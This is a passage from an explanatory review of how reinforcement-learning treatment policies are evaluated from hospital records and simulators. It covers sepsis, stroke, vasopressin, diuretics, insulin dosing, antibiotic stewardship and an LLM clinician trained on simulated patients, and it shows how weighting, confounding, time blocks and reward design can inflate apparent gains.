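The variant can also completely hide a lethal error in a small group of patients. The policy described earlier has 18% mortality for most patients and 90% for a small group with a heart condition, whom it gives far too much fluid. If no clinician ever gave such patients that much fluid, they all have a weight of zero and drop out of both the total and the divisor. The estimated mortality is then 18%, and a larger database would give the same estimate if its clinicians also never gave these patients so much fluid.

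### How many patients are left

Even the patients who do match may carry very unequal weights, so counting them overstates the evidence. Evaluators use the *effective sample size* instead:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of patients. Suppose instead that ten records match the policy, nine with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 91. The effective sample size is then 100² / (9 + 91²), or about 1.2. Weighted importance sampling would give an estimated survival rate of at least 91% if the heavily weighted patient lived and at most 9% if that patient died.

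The longer a treatment lasts, the fewer records match the policy at every decision. The AI Clinician's records contain up to 18 decisions, one every four hours. If a policy agrees with clinicians half the time, and each agreement is independent of the others, the chance that all 18 decisions match is 1 in 2¹⁸, or about 1 in 262,000. The 79,073 admissions in the AI Clinician's external test would contain 0.3 such records on average. Matches are somewhat more common in practice, because many records are shorter and a clinician who agrees with the policy in one four-hour block will often agree in the next. If the policy is partly random, partial matches can also receive a small weight.

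Effective sample sizes in practice are still low. Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a sepsis policy on 3,855 patients and found an effective sample size of only a few dozen. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) evaluated a policy for stroke drugs on 44,894 patients and found an effective sample size of 94, even though there were only two decisions per patient. That is 0.21% of the sample, and Rhee cites 10% as a common minimum for a reliable estimate. One patient's weight reached 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

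An effective sample this small is unreliable for detecting rare harm. If the dangerous condition affects one patient in 200, a random sample of 94 patients has about a 62% chance of including no one with it.

Gottesman and colleagues point out that the effective sample is larger when the new policy stays close to what clinicians already do. They conclude that records are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments. This is a problem because records usually provide the least evidence about the most promising policies.

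### Predicting what would have happened

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids throwing away the patients who don't match. It fits a new Q-function for one fixed policy, written π.

1. Start with a Q-number of zero for every state and treatment.
2. For each recorded step, compute a target, r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the treatment that the policy would give in the patient's next state.
3. Adjust the Q-function so that its value for the recorded state and treatment comes close to the target.
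4. Repeat until the values settle, then average Q(s, π(s)) over the states in which patients started.

The target resembles the one in Q-learning, but it uses the value of the treatment the policy would choose instead of the highest value among all treatments. The evaluation therefore doesn't tend to select the most overrated treatment at every step. But the policy may already have learned to choose overrated treatments, and if clinicians rarely gave them, the new Q-function's estimates of their effects are also guesses. Rhee calls the method "least problematic" for the stroke data, and a stronger endorsement would be hard to justify.

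Some developers skip this step and report the Q-numbers that the learner produced in training. Across about 450 training runs on the stroke data, Rhee found that the gains over physicians estimated from these Q-numbers were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. The true gain is unknown, so the ratio measures only how much the two estimates disagree. Separate evidence supports trusting the lower estimate more. According to Rhee, Tang and Wiens showed in 2021 that fitted Q-evaluation ranked policies nearly correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with less than 0.3 for direct Q-numbers.

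### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In February 2019, Jeter and colleagues posted a critique of the AI Clinician, and its developers replied a month later. Jeter's team had trained its own model on 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. A policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians in most of the team's runs.

Komorowski and colleagues attributed this to the weighting. A patient who received any drug has zero weight under a no-drug policy, so the policy's score comes only from the healthiest patients. They denied that the AI Clinician had benefited in the same way. They argued that if its score had come from untreated healthy patients, it would mostly have recommended no treatment, but it recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave.

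That rules out the simplest version of the problem. But according to the same explanation, the method can still rank an absurd policy above real doctors when the patients whose treatment matched the policy are healthier than the rest. This can happen even with policies that prescribe drugs. It may well have happened in the patient state that Ji and colleagues examined, where the AI Clinician's advice was based on six survivors.

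The reply also described a check on the model's accuracy, in which the developers simulated 2.5 million courses of illness under the clinicians' own policy. The model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, and the true figure was 22.5%. This shows that the model can reproduce the results of the treatments that clinicians chose, but it is weak evidence about a policy that chooses different treatments.

Jeter's team had also shown the doses that their model suggested for one patient, whose mean arterial pressure doctors had left at about 50 for more than ten hours. The developers objected that this model was different from their own, and that they did not believe in "proof-by-example" because outliers are always to be expected. The point about outliers is a reasonable defence of a claim about average survival, but safety testers are looking for outliers. However, an outlier counts against a system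 only if that system produced it.

The AI Clinician's developers knew about these problems. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal co-wrote the guidelines with Gottesman and colleagues, and they called off-policy evaluation a very difficult problem in their reply to Jeter.

In 2024, Luo, Pan, Watkinson and Zhu extended the criticism to the whole field in a position paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination*. Rhee cites it among audits that cast doubt on whether the reported gains reflect real benefit from treatment. Luo's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (2025), continues this re-examination using intensive-care records of sepsis. Luo standardises the rewards, applies several evaluation methods to separate groups of patients, and argues that researchers should compare learned policies with supervised learning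 and simple rules. Luo's own comparisons include a policy that picks treatments at random.

Such comparisons test the evaluation method as well as the policy. If a method scores random doses or no treatment highly, a high score for a learned policy is weak evidence that the policy is good. Jeter's no-drug policy was a test of this kind, and it takes almost no effort to run.

### What the doctors saw and the records left out

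A larger effective sample would not fix *confounding*, the other main problem. In a standard example from Gottesman and colleagues, severely ill patients may get fluids earlier than healthier ones and still do worse, so a careless analysis would conclude that early fluids are harmful. An evaluator can correct for this if the records contain whatever led doctors to treat some patients differently, but they often don't.

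Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the data, but doctors can see at the bedside that half are stable and half are deteriorating. They give a vasopressor to 50 of the stable patients and 450 of the deteriorating ones, and 300 of these 500 survive. Importance sampling estimates that 60% would survive under a policy that treats all 1,000. The true rate could be higher or lower, because it depends on how many of the survivors were stable, which the records don't show.

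- If all 50 treated stable patients lived, so did 250 of the 450 deteriorating ones (56%), and the policy's survival rate is the average of 100% and 56%, or 78%.
- If all 50 died, because the drug is lethal to stable patients, then 300 of the 450 deteriorating ones lived (67%), and the policy's survival rate is the average of 0% and 67%, or 33%.

The data are the same in both cases, and adding more patients would not show which one is true. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) proves the general rule for a single decision. Merging different patients into one kind of record loses nothing needed to evaluate the policy if, for each treatment that matters, all the merged patients have the same correct importance weight. Otherwise, the data can leave the policy's value undetermined, whatever the sample size. The example fails this condition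 because the correct weight is 10 for a treated stable patient and 1.1 for a treated deteriorating one.

The AI Clinician's choice of variables removes some differences between patients, and sorting patients into states removes more. The theorem doesn't show how much harm this did, which depends on how differently doctors treated patients in the same state, and why.

Researchers can check the weights by comparing patients who received different series of doses. If the weights are right, the groups should, after weighting, resemble each other in age, blood pressure and everything else on record. Statisticians call this *covariate balance*. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (July 2026), Spear, Pope and Sebire applied the check to the usual sepsis data, with 18 time steps and 25 combinations of doses. On patients held back for testing, the weights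 improved the balance for only the first two steps. With fluids alone, which leaves five possible doses, the improvement lasted for four.

After that, there were too many possible dose sequences for the number of patients, and the weights became so large that some calculations exceeded the range of numbers a computer can store. Evaluators usually handle extreme weights by capping them or by dividing them by their average, as weighted importance sampling in effect does. Both methods made the data look balanced for much longer, but Spear and colleagues show that this apparent balance is misleading late in the record. For example, once nearly every weight exceeds the cap, all patients count equally, and the check only compares the unweighted groups with themselves.

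Spear and colleagues suggest that the sepsis studies may be biased, either by confounding or by a poor model of the clinicians' choices, or that the check itself may break down over such long treatments. Noise would make the check fail even without hidden confounding, so the failure doesn't prove that the published results are wrong. But after about eight hours of treatment, researchers can't use this check, which is one of the standard ways to show that such results are right.

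### When the reward measures how ill patients were

Rhee's stroke study is mainly about confounding introduced through the reward. The data come from a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke admissions at 20 large hospitals. Rhee used the 44,894 patients with complete data who were admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. The policy chose among six combinations of drugs that prevent clots or lower cholesterol, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

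Of five families of learning algorithm, none showed a gain over physicians in a first comparison. On the patients admitted after 2018, however, the main algorithm appeared to beat them by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for early worsening of the stroke, a clinically sensible change, the gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). On this scale one full point of disability is 0.167, so the apparent gain was only about 6% of a point. A reader who looked only at the p-value might still have been impressed. (The p-value is too optimistic in any case, because it comes from 15 overlapping analyses of the same patients.)

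Rhee suspected that the reward mostly measured how ill patients were on arrival. A mild stroke usually leaves little disability whatever the treatment, and doctors treat mild and severe strokes differently, so a drug given mostly for mild strokes can appear more effective than it is. To test this, Rhee trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability from 743 facts known before treatment. The predictions accounted for 70% of the variation in outcomes. Rhee then subtracted the predicted outcome from the actual one and rewarded only the difference, with a similar correction to the penalty for early worsening. The gain fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.291).

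One way to check an estimated difference between two policies is to subtract each patient's prognosis on arrival from the scores. The prognosis is the same whichever policy treats the patient, so subtracting it changes both scores equally and leaves the true difference unchanged. If the estimated difference shrinks, something was wrong with the estimate.

The three-month comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correcting the reward, because the change also removed a penalty for death and a bonus for a very good recovery. In a second comparison, on 35,744 patients followed for a year, the final reward included neither, and the estimated gain still fell from 0.0133 (p = 0.001) to −0.0004. Correcting only the final reward in the three-month data, and leaving the penalty for early worsening unchanged, lowered the estimate to −0.0065. Estimates that change this much with how the reward is calculated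 can't support a claim of benefit of about the same size.

The apparent gain had passed a standard test for confounding. The *E-value* is the strength that an unrecorded factor would need, in its links to both treatment and outcome, to explain a result away. For a risk ratio RR above 1 it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The stroke result had an E-value of about 18, so an unrecorded factor would need a very large effect to explain it away. Rhee's conversion of the gain into a risk ratio is not standard and probably makes the E-value too high. The E-value also covers only factors missing from the records, so it does not address stroke severity, which was recorded.

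The correction could also have removed some real benefit. Rhee estimates the loss at no more than 27%, so the true gain would still be very small. The study provides little evidence about longer treatments, because 98% of the information about a patient was the same at both decisions. There was also little room for improvement, since over 80% of patients with an irregular heartbeat already received the recommended anticoagulants.

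Rhee programmed four rules to block drugs that guidelines forbid, such as clot-preventing drugs within a day of clot-dissolving treatment. According to the appendix, the policy would have broken one of these rules 6% of the time if they had not been enforced. This matters more for safety than the policy's estimated average outcome, which was about equal to that of physicians and did not reveal the violations.

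Rhee proposes a six-step checklist for future studies:

1. Confirm the result with fitted Q-evaluation.
2. Require an effective sample size of at least 10%.
3. Calculate an E-value.
4. Remove prognosis from the reward.
5. Confirm the finding with methods outside reinforcement learning.
6. Check that it is stable across subgroups.

According to Rhee, three widely cited papers, including the AI Clinician paper, did not report step 1. The checklist also has serious limits. Rhee is the study's only author and works for JLK Inc., a medical AI company in Seoul. Rhee drew up the steps after seeing the results from this one registry, and nobody has yet validated them on other data. The steps mostly test whether an average gain is real, so a policy that makes rare but lethal errors could pass all six.

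### The best positive case: when to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS) makes the best case so far for a policy learned and tested on records alone. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine. They trained a policy on the records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals, divided into one-hour blocks for up to 120 hours. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate, which builds up in the blood when circulation is poor. They then tested the policy on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals in three separate databases.

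The policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of those patients, while clinicians started it in 31%. Weighted importance sampling favoured the policy. After adjustment for recorded differences, patients whose treatment agreed with the policy in a given hour also had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital than patients whose treatment didn't (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). This result was consistent across the three databases. Simple rules, such as starting vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose passes 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, did worse than the clinicians.

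The team checked their method for false results by testing whether agreement with the policy was linked to dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, which no treatment could plausibly affect. They found no significant link, but the estimate was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44, so the test could have missed a bias as large as the reported benefit.

None of this can establish that earlier vasopressin caused the lower mortality. The study's E-value is 1.46, so an unrecorded factor associated with both agreement and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 each could account for the whole association. Applying the same formula to the end of the confidence interval closer to no effect gives about 1.27, so a factor of that strength could make the result statistically insignificant. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon surgeons dealt with it, and either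 could be such a factor. Kalimouttou and colleagues also suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of more vigilant care, and vigilant staff probably do many other things sooner as well.

The kidney result also calls for caution. Patients whose treatment agreed with the policy had less than half the odds of needing dialysis or similar support (odds ratio 0.47). The Bottom Line's *OVISS* (2025), an appraisal on a website for intensive-care clinicians, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant survival benefit and little improvement in kidney function. Those trials did not test this policy, and better timing might help. But given their results, an effect this large looks more like a difference between patients than a benefit of better timing.

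Some of the results depended on the team's modeling choices. With two-hour blocks, or with equal weights for the parts of the reward, the link with mortality was no longer significant. With a discount of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio weakened to 0.91 and its interval included 1. Each change produces a somewhat different policy, so these aren't pure tests of the original one, but the sensitivity to the discount still matters because doctors have no way to say which value is right for a patient in shock.

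The Bottom Line found the reward arbitrary too. Death subtracted 20 points and each hour survived in intensive care added one, so before counting the reward's other items, a patient who recovered and left after 24 hours scored the same as one who died after 44. It also noted that the learning method could choose, without penalty, treatments never given in a particular state, and that weighted importance sampling gives less weight to the difficult cases where the policy and clinicians disagree. A severe error is most likely in those cases. The reward did not account for the loss of fingers to poor circulation, although the policy would give a second vasopressor to nearly three times as many patients.

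Even so, the reviewer favoured testing such a policy on real patients, with a human checking its decisions for danger. Kalimouttou and colleagues also say that bedside use would first require randomised trials. OVISS is a fairly persuasive reason to run one.

### Other hospitals and later years

Testing on 227 outside hospitals makes it unlikely that the OVISS result is specific to Californian records, but it can't remove a bias that hospitals share. If vigilant doctors everywhere start vasopressin early, the same misleading association will appear in every database.

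The databases also differ in ways that could change what a policy recommends. Clinicians in the Pennsylvania hospitals typically started vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose was 0.6 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.14 in California. At the onset of shock, 57% of the Pennsylvania patients were on a ventilator, but only 1% of those in Boston. A gap that wide probably reflects differences in record-keeping as well as in patients. Ventilation is one of the policy's inputs, so the same patient could appear to be in a different state depending on which hospital entered the data.

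Researchers can also make external test data cleaner than most hospitals' records. In the data for the AI Clinician's external test, Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different labels for norepinephrine prescriptions. They excluded every hospital whose data they doubted, including many that did not record infusion pump rates. This was sensible for research, but the test therefore left out the hospitals where bad data would be most likely to make the policy's recommendations wrong.

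Gottesman and colleagues warn that a policy may fail in the same hospital a year later if standards of treatment change. Rhee found some sign of this in the stroke registry, where a policy trained on patients from before the 2018 guidelines matched only 65.4% of doctors' later decisions. The figure is hard to interpret because a learned policy is supposed to differ from doctors' decisions sometimes. Policies trained on all years matched 62% to 72% of decisions, depending on how Rhee divided the treatment into steps.

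A study of loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, provides a better test of a policy on later patients. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) used 36,570 admissions of patients who needed oxygen at one Michigan hospital. They trained their policy on admissions from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on the 6,805 from 2019. Their method, PROP-RL, makes one decision a day, whether to give a diuretic, for at most eight days.

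PROP-RL also defers to clinicians wherever the choice seems to make little difference to survival. The policy deferred in 36 of its 60 patient states, recommended the clinicians' usual choice in 22, and went against it in only two. The effective sample size was 3,168, nearly half of the test admissions. The team estimated that the policy would cut mortality in 2019 from 6.2% to 5.7%, though the margin of error for that reduction just reached zero. When they removed the deference, none of the resulting policies had an effective sample size of even 10%, so they could not evaluate any of them reliably.

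This is good practice, and it supports the view that records are better evidence for small changes than for large ones. However, the test covers only one later year at one hospital. Most of the estimated benefit comes from the two states in which the policy always gives a diuretic but clinicians gave one about a third of the time. Patients in those states tended to have mildly impaired kidneys, which the team thinks may explain the doctors' reluctance. If doctors gave the drug only to patients who looked strong enough to tolerate it, the estimate would credit the policy with the benefit of that selection, even though the policy would give the drug to every patient in those states.

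Among the 2,152 admissions that passed through either state, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2% under the new policy. The effective sample size was 550, so the lower rate corresponds to about 12 deaths. If always giving the diuretic caused fatal kidney failure in one in a thousand of these patients, a sample of 550 would include about 0.55 cases on average.

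## Experiments on simulated patients

A *simulator* is a program that calculates how a virtual patient's condition changes after each treatment. Researchers can test different policies on the same virtual patients, which is impossible with old records, and count the deaths under each policy. They can also create as many dangerous cases as they like and observe the effects of lethal doses without harming anyone.

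Simulated patients do not show harms that the simulator's designers left out. Insulin, for example, lowers potassium as well as glucose, and a severe fall in potassium can stop the heart. A simulator that tracks only glucose would not penalize a policy that would kill real patients this way.

This limit matters most when researchers want to show that a particular policy is safe, because the virtual patients must then respond like real ones in every way that could cause harm. It matters less when they want to check a research method, such as a way of estimating a policy's value from records, because they then mainly need a setting where they know the right answer. If a method fails on simple virtual patients with plenty of data, there is little reason to trust it on hospital records. Success is weaker evidence, because the method could still fail under the harder conditions of a hospital.

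### A virtual trial of insulin dosing

Frost and colleagues, at University College London, used a simulator to check a step that most studies take without testing it, the conversion of irregularly timed records to a regular timetable. Clinicians may act within minutes when a patient deteriorates and after hours when nothing changes, but most learning programs expect evenly spaced decisions. Researchers therefore change the timing of the records, for example by cutting them into equal blocks and averaging what happened in each. Of the 50 studies the team reviewed, 43 had converted their records in some such way.

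The virtual patients came from the UVA/Padova simulator, a model of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies before human trials. The team used ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children, each with their own insulin sensitivity, glycogen stores and rate of stomach emptying. They used 18 of the 30 for training, six for choosing when to stop training, and six for the final test.

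A policy received the patient's current glucose, the insulin rate, the time of day and any recent carbohydrate intake, and it set a new insulin rate. That rate then stayed in force for a random period of between ten minutes and two hours. A run lasted 48 hours unless glucose fell below 10 mg/dL or rose above 600 mg/dL, which ended it early with a penalty of 10,000 points. Otherwise, the score for each ten-minute step depended on the glucose level x:

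g(x) = 15.09 × [(ln x)^1.084 − 5.381]²

The reward is 5.1 − g(x), multiplied by ten when positive. It is about +51 at a healthy glucose of 110 mg/dL, roughly zero at 70 and 180, and −19 at 40, a level that can cause seizures. Ten minutes at 110 therefore more than offset 20 minutes at 40, so a good total score doesn't rule out dangerous episodes. The team also reported the time spent in the healthy range and the share of runs that ended early.

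To stand in for clinicians, the team trained a policy by trial and error on the virtual patients and stopped at a version that was competent but imperfect, at about 70% to 80% of its best performance. It generated ten million steps of records, which the team prepared in three ways:

- *Unprocessed* records keep the actual time and length of each decision.
- *Interpolated* records treat every ten-minute step as a separate decision, so a rate that stayed the same for an hour becomes six decisions.
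- *Blocked* records replace the individual values with averages over two or four hours.

Three algorithms learned from each version, with 50 training runs each. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded decisions. Implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning are designed to improve on them while staying close to treatments in the data.

When trained on unprocessed records, both Q-learning algorithms clearly beat the stand-in clinician. Results worsened with interpolated records, and worsened further with two-hour and then four-hour blocks. Every algorithm trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the stand-in clinician, and up to 60% worse than the same algorithm trained on unprocessed records. Implicit Q-learning on interpolated records was the only algorithm to beat the clinician after resampling, and it did so by a modest margin.

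When behavioural cloning was trained on blocked records, nearly all its runs ended early because glucose became extremely low or high. The algorithm copied a competent clinician from distorted records and didn't search for better treatments, so these failures can't have come from overestimating a rare dose that happened to be followed by a good result.

The team then compared the true scores with estimates from fitted Q-evaluation. The estimates were reasonably accurate on unprocessed and interpolated records, but on blocked records they predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. A developer with only the blocked records would have estimated a large improvement and might have started a trial in patients, although the policies were no better than the clinician they had learned from, and often worse.

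The effect might be smaller in hospitals, where clinicians tend to act sooner when a patient is getting worse. The simulated decisions came at random times. Frost and colleagues also note that a policy with so few inputs may lose more from averaging than one with dozens. The policies trained on four-hour blocks were never tested at that interval. They made a decision every ten minutes in one version of the test and at random intervals of up to two hours in the other. A hospital that consulted such a policy every four hours might get better results than the trial suggests, but a patient whose glucose was falling fast would have to wait for the next decision.

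### How a time block reverses cause and effect

The same team found part of the explanation in real records. They searched the MIMIC-IV records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions for insulin changes that followed an abnormal glucose reading. Clinicians increased the insulin after a reading above 10 mmol/L in 39,342 cases, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and reduced or stopped it after a reading below 3.9 mmol/L in 2,049 cases, with a median delay of 8 minutes.

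In over 70% of these pairs, the reading and the response fell within the same time block, such as 8:00 to 12:00 or 12:00 to 16:00, so they appeared in reverse order.

1. A patient's glucose stays at 7 mmol/L all morning, on 2 units of insulin an hour.
2. At 12:30 the glucose is 15, and at 12:44 a nurse raises the insulin to 6 units an hour. The glucose then falls, and its average for the afternoon block is 11.
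3. The processed record describes the patient by the previous block's glucose, 7, and pairs it with the average insulin rate for the afternoon, about 5.3 units an hour.
4. The patient's next recorded state is the afternoon's average glucose, 11.

According to the processed record, a patient with normal glucose received a lot of insulin, and the patient's glucose then rose. The reading that prompted the change in dose now looks like a result of that change. A policy that copied this decision would give 5.3 units of insulin an hour to patients with normal glucose, which could lower their glucose to a dangerous level.

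The reversal may be even more dangerous when glucose is low. If a nurse stops the insulin because of a reading of 3, the processed record shows normal glucose, then a cut in insulin, then low glucose, so continuing the insulin would seem to prevent the drop in glucose.

Shorter blocks help only modestly. If a response comes 14 minutes after a reading, and the reading is equally likely to fall anywhere in a block, both fall in the same block 94% of the time with four-hour blocks and 77% of the time with one-hour blocks.

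Averaging can also hide an emergency. If a patient's glucose is 2.5 mmol/L for one hour and 7.5 for the next three, the average is 6.25, which is normal. Frost and colleagues found that dividing the real records into time blocks hid many episodes of high and low glucose and often merged several insulin changes into one.

Developers could instead pair each dose with measurements from its own block, but this causes a different timing error, because those measurements can include the dose's effect. Suppose a septic patient's mean arterial pressure is 50 for the first 20 minutes of a four-hour block, until norepinephrine raises it to 70 for the rest. The average is 68, so the record shows a patient with adequate pressure who received norepinephrine. The doctor has to decide while the pressure is still 50, and the policy's training data may include few patients recorded at that pressure.

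Researchers call this *look-ahead bias* because the state contains information from after the decision. The recommended remedy is to use measurements from the preceding block. Frost and colleagues did this, which produced the reversed insulin records. With blocks this long, either choice misrepresents what clinicians were responding to.

Frost and colleagues didn't count reversals in sepsis treatment, but similar errors probably affect the AI Clinician and most of its successors. These systems used four-hour blocks, while doctors also respond to falling blood pressure within minutes. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 sepsis studies, ten of which used only four-hour blocks.

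Sun and Tang compared blocks of one, two, four and eight hours on the same MIMIC-III patients, pairing each state with the treatment in the following block. The ranking depended on how they trained the policies, but one-hour and two-hour blocks gave the best and most stable results overall when the model of clinicians' habits stayed fixed during training. These results are estimates from weighted importance sampling, and shorter blocks make them noisier by adding decisions. An 80-hour record contains 20 decisions with four-hour blocks and 80 with one-hour blocks. They had to cap the weights to make the comparison workable.

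Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the actual decision times. Their learning programs used a *semi-Markov* model, which allows the time between decisions to vary. The target for each Q-number becomes

r + γ^Δt V(s′)

where Δt is the time until the next decision and r is the total reward collected in the meantime, discounted in the same way. With a discount of 0.99 for each ten-minute step, the program multiplies the value of the next state by 0.99 if the next decision comes after ten minutes, and by 0.99⁶, or about 0.94, if it comes after an hour.

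In the virtual trial, only policies trained this way on unprocessed records consistently increased the time in the healthy range and reduced the share of runs that ended early. Using very short time steps instead worked less well. Frost and colleagues suspect this is because a two-hour infusion then becomes 12 separate decisions, each another chance to make a mistake that leads to unfamiliar states. Only one of the 50 studies they reviewed explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

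### Invented diseases with known answers

*EpiCare*, a 2024 benchmark by Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, tested both learning algorithms and evaluation methods on eight randomly generated fictional diseases. Each disease has several hidden states with overlapping symptoms, and a treatment that works in one state may fail in another. The goal is to bring the patient into remission by choosing among 16 treatments. A patient whose symptoms become extreme has an adverse event.

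For each disease, the team simulated a randomised trial with 131,072 courses of treatment, trained the learning programs on the results, and ran every trained policy on 1,000 new courses. They compared the policies with a stand-in for usual care that uses the average effect of each treatment but has no access to the patient's hidden state. The stand-in also avoids any treatment that would worsen an already severe symptom.

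Conservative Q-learning had the best results overall. Implicit Q-learning and a deep Q-network, a standard neural-network form of Q-learning, also beat usual care. The deep Q-network may have achieved a higher average reward than implicit Q-learning, but it caused more adverse events. Hargrave and colleagues attribute the additional events to its tendency to overestimate future rewards. A developer who compared only the average rewards of these two methods could have chosen the more dangerous one.

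The programs also had far more data than most medical projects. Each simulated trial was more than seven times as large as the set of 17,083 admissions used to develop the AI Clinician. Hargrave and colleagues conclude that the advantage over usual care doesn't appear to hold with the small or moderate amounts of data typical of healthcare.

They also compared the true results with predictions from five common methods of off-policy evaluation, and concluded that these methods can't be trusted to predict a policy's performance. Confounding probably doesn't explain the poor predictions, because the data came from simulated randomised trials. Frost and colleagues did get accurate estimates from unprocessed records, but they used fitted Q-evaluation and had ten million steps of data, whereas four of the five methods in EpiCare were forms of importance sampling. The insulin trial did not test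 whether fitted Q-evaluation would be as accurate with the amount of data in a typical hospital study.

Because the diseases are invented, a high score in EpiCare doesn't support using a policy on any real patient.

### A penalty for resistance that backfired

Simulators can also reveal side effects, including some caused by attempts to prevent harm. In *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward*, Lee and Liu (2026) trained a policy to prescribe antibiotics to 200 virtual patients over 30 days. Each patient can carry drug-susceptible and drug-resistant bacteria, and both kinds can spread through the ward. The policy chooses among three hypothetical drugs with narrow, intermediate and broad spectra.

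The reward goes up when an infection shrinks and down for costs and treatment failures. It also includes a penalty for resistance:

penalty = η (ρᵢ + 20 ρₚ²)

Here ρᵢ is the share of the patient's bacteria that are resistant, ρₚ is the average share across the ward, and η sets the size of the penalty. With η at 0.4, the policy ended with an average resistant share of 48%, compared with 63% for random prescribing. It also brought 48% of infections under control at least once, compared with 33%.

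Lee and Liu then trained three more policies with η at 0.2, 1.5 and 3.5. The policy with the largest penalty ended with more resistance and fewer cures than the other two, though it still did better than random prescribing and two simple fixed rules. It had almost stopped using the broad-spectrum drug, and Lee and Liu suggest that severe infections may therefore have cleared more slowly, giving resistant bacteria more time to spread. They trained only one policy at each setting, so the difference could also be due to chance.

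The drugs' parameters suggest a more specific mechanism, though nobody has tested it. While an infection is small, the daily growth rate of each kind of bacteria is its natural growth minus the body's clearance minus the drug's effect. For resistant bacteria under the broad-spectrum drug, that is 0.55 − 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.05. The same calculation gives these daily rates for moderate and severe infections:

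| Drug | Susceptible bacteria | Resistant bacteria | Ratio of resistant to susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-spectrum | −1.70 | +0.12 | +1.82 |
| Intermediate | −1.90 | +0.26 | +2.16 |
| Broad-spectrum | −2.00 | −0.05 | +1.95 |

Only the broad-spectrum drug reduces the number of resistant bacteria. But it kills susceptible bacteria much faster, so the resistant share rises more quickly than under the narrow-spectrum drug. Because the resistance penalty is based on this share, a heavy penalty gives the policy a short-term incentive to avoid the only drug that works against resistant bacteria. If those bacteria then multiply and spread, resistance across the ward rises. Penalizing the share may therefore have encouraged the wrong treatment.

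Lee and Liu tested robustness by raising and lowering two transmission rates and the mutation rate by 20%, one at a time. The resistant share under the main policy stayed between 46% and 50%. But they didn't vary the strength of the drugs. If the broad-spectrum drug were 10% weaker against resistant bacteria, their growth rate under it in the table would be zero instead of −0.05, and none of the three drugs would reduce them.

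The simulation omits other harms. Its drugs are never toxic and never lead to *Clostridioides difficile*, a sometimes fatal bowel infection that often follows antibiotic treatment. The term for adverse effects is only a small fixed penalty for a patient who isn't cured. The main policy chose the broad-spectrum drug in 57% of its decisions, and the simulator can't show how many patients that would have harmed.

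### Simulated patients who hide their symptoms

A newer kind of simulator uses a language model to play the patient in a conversation. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as a clinician. The model held text consultations of up to 60 turns with simulated patients, then submitted a diagnosis, an urgency level and a management plan. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded each consultation against the correct answers, and the grade served as the reward.

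In one training case, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips. She mentions only "a blood pressure pill" unless the clinician asks for its name. The pill is lisinopril, which can cause swelling that blocks the airway. She started it two weeks ago. In the published example, the model asked for the name, identified the cause and sent her to emergency care.

The training set also included 2,583 *adversarial* cases, in which the patient's behaviour makes a dangerous mistake more likely. A patient might play down the symptoms of a heart attack and refuse to call an ambulance, or ask for opioids while concealing an addiction. At the highest difficulty, the patient keeps up the deception for several turns and deflects even direct questions. The theory recommends practice on simulated disasters, and these cases are a form of it, but they made up only about 2% of the training mix.

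The reward was a clinical score from 0 to 3, minus penalties. Missing a warning sign subtracted 3 points, as did a contraindicated action such as prescribing those opioids. An otherwise perfect consultation with one missed warning sign therefore scored 0. Good work elsewhere could still offset this penalty, since raising the clinical score by 0.3 in each of ten consultations added as much reward as avoiding one missed warning sign. Total penalties were also capped at 3 points, so missing a warning sign and then prescribing a dangerous drug reduced the reward no more than either error alone.

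Liévin and colleagues compared the model before and after this training on 200 new adversarial cases.

| Failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a warning sign | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Recommended a contraindicated action | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Rated the case as less urgent than it was | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The first two improvements are large, but the third could be due to chance. The last row represents eight cases before training and nine after, too few to show a change in either direction. Even after training, the model missed a warning sign in nearly a third of the cases, though the cases were designed to be difficult.

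The trained model would have looked better if judged only on its diagnoses, which were good in 88% of the same cases, up from 81%. It missed a warning sign in 31.5% of the cases, so at least 19.5% had both a good diagnosis and a missed warning sign.

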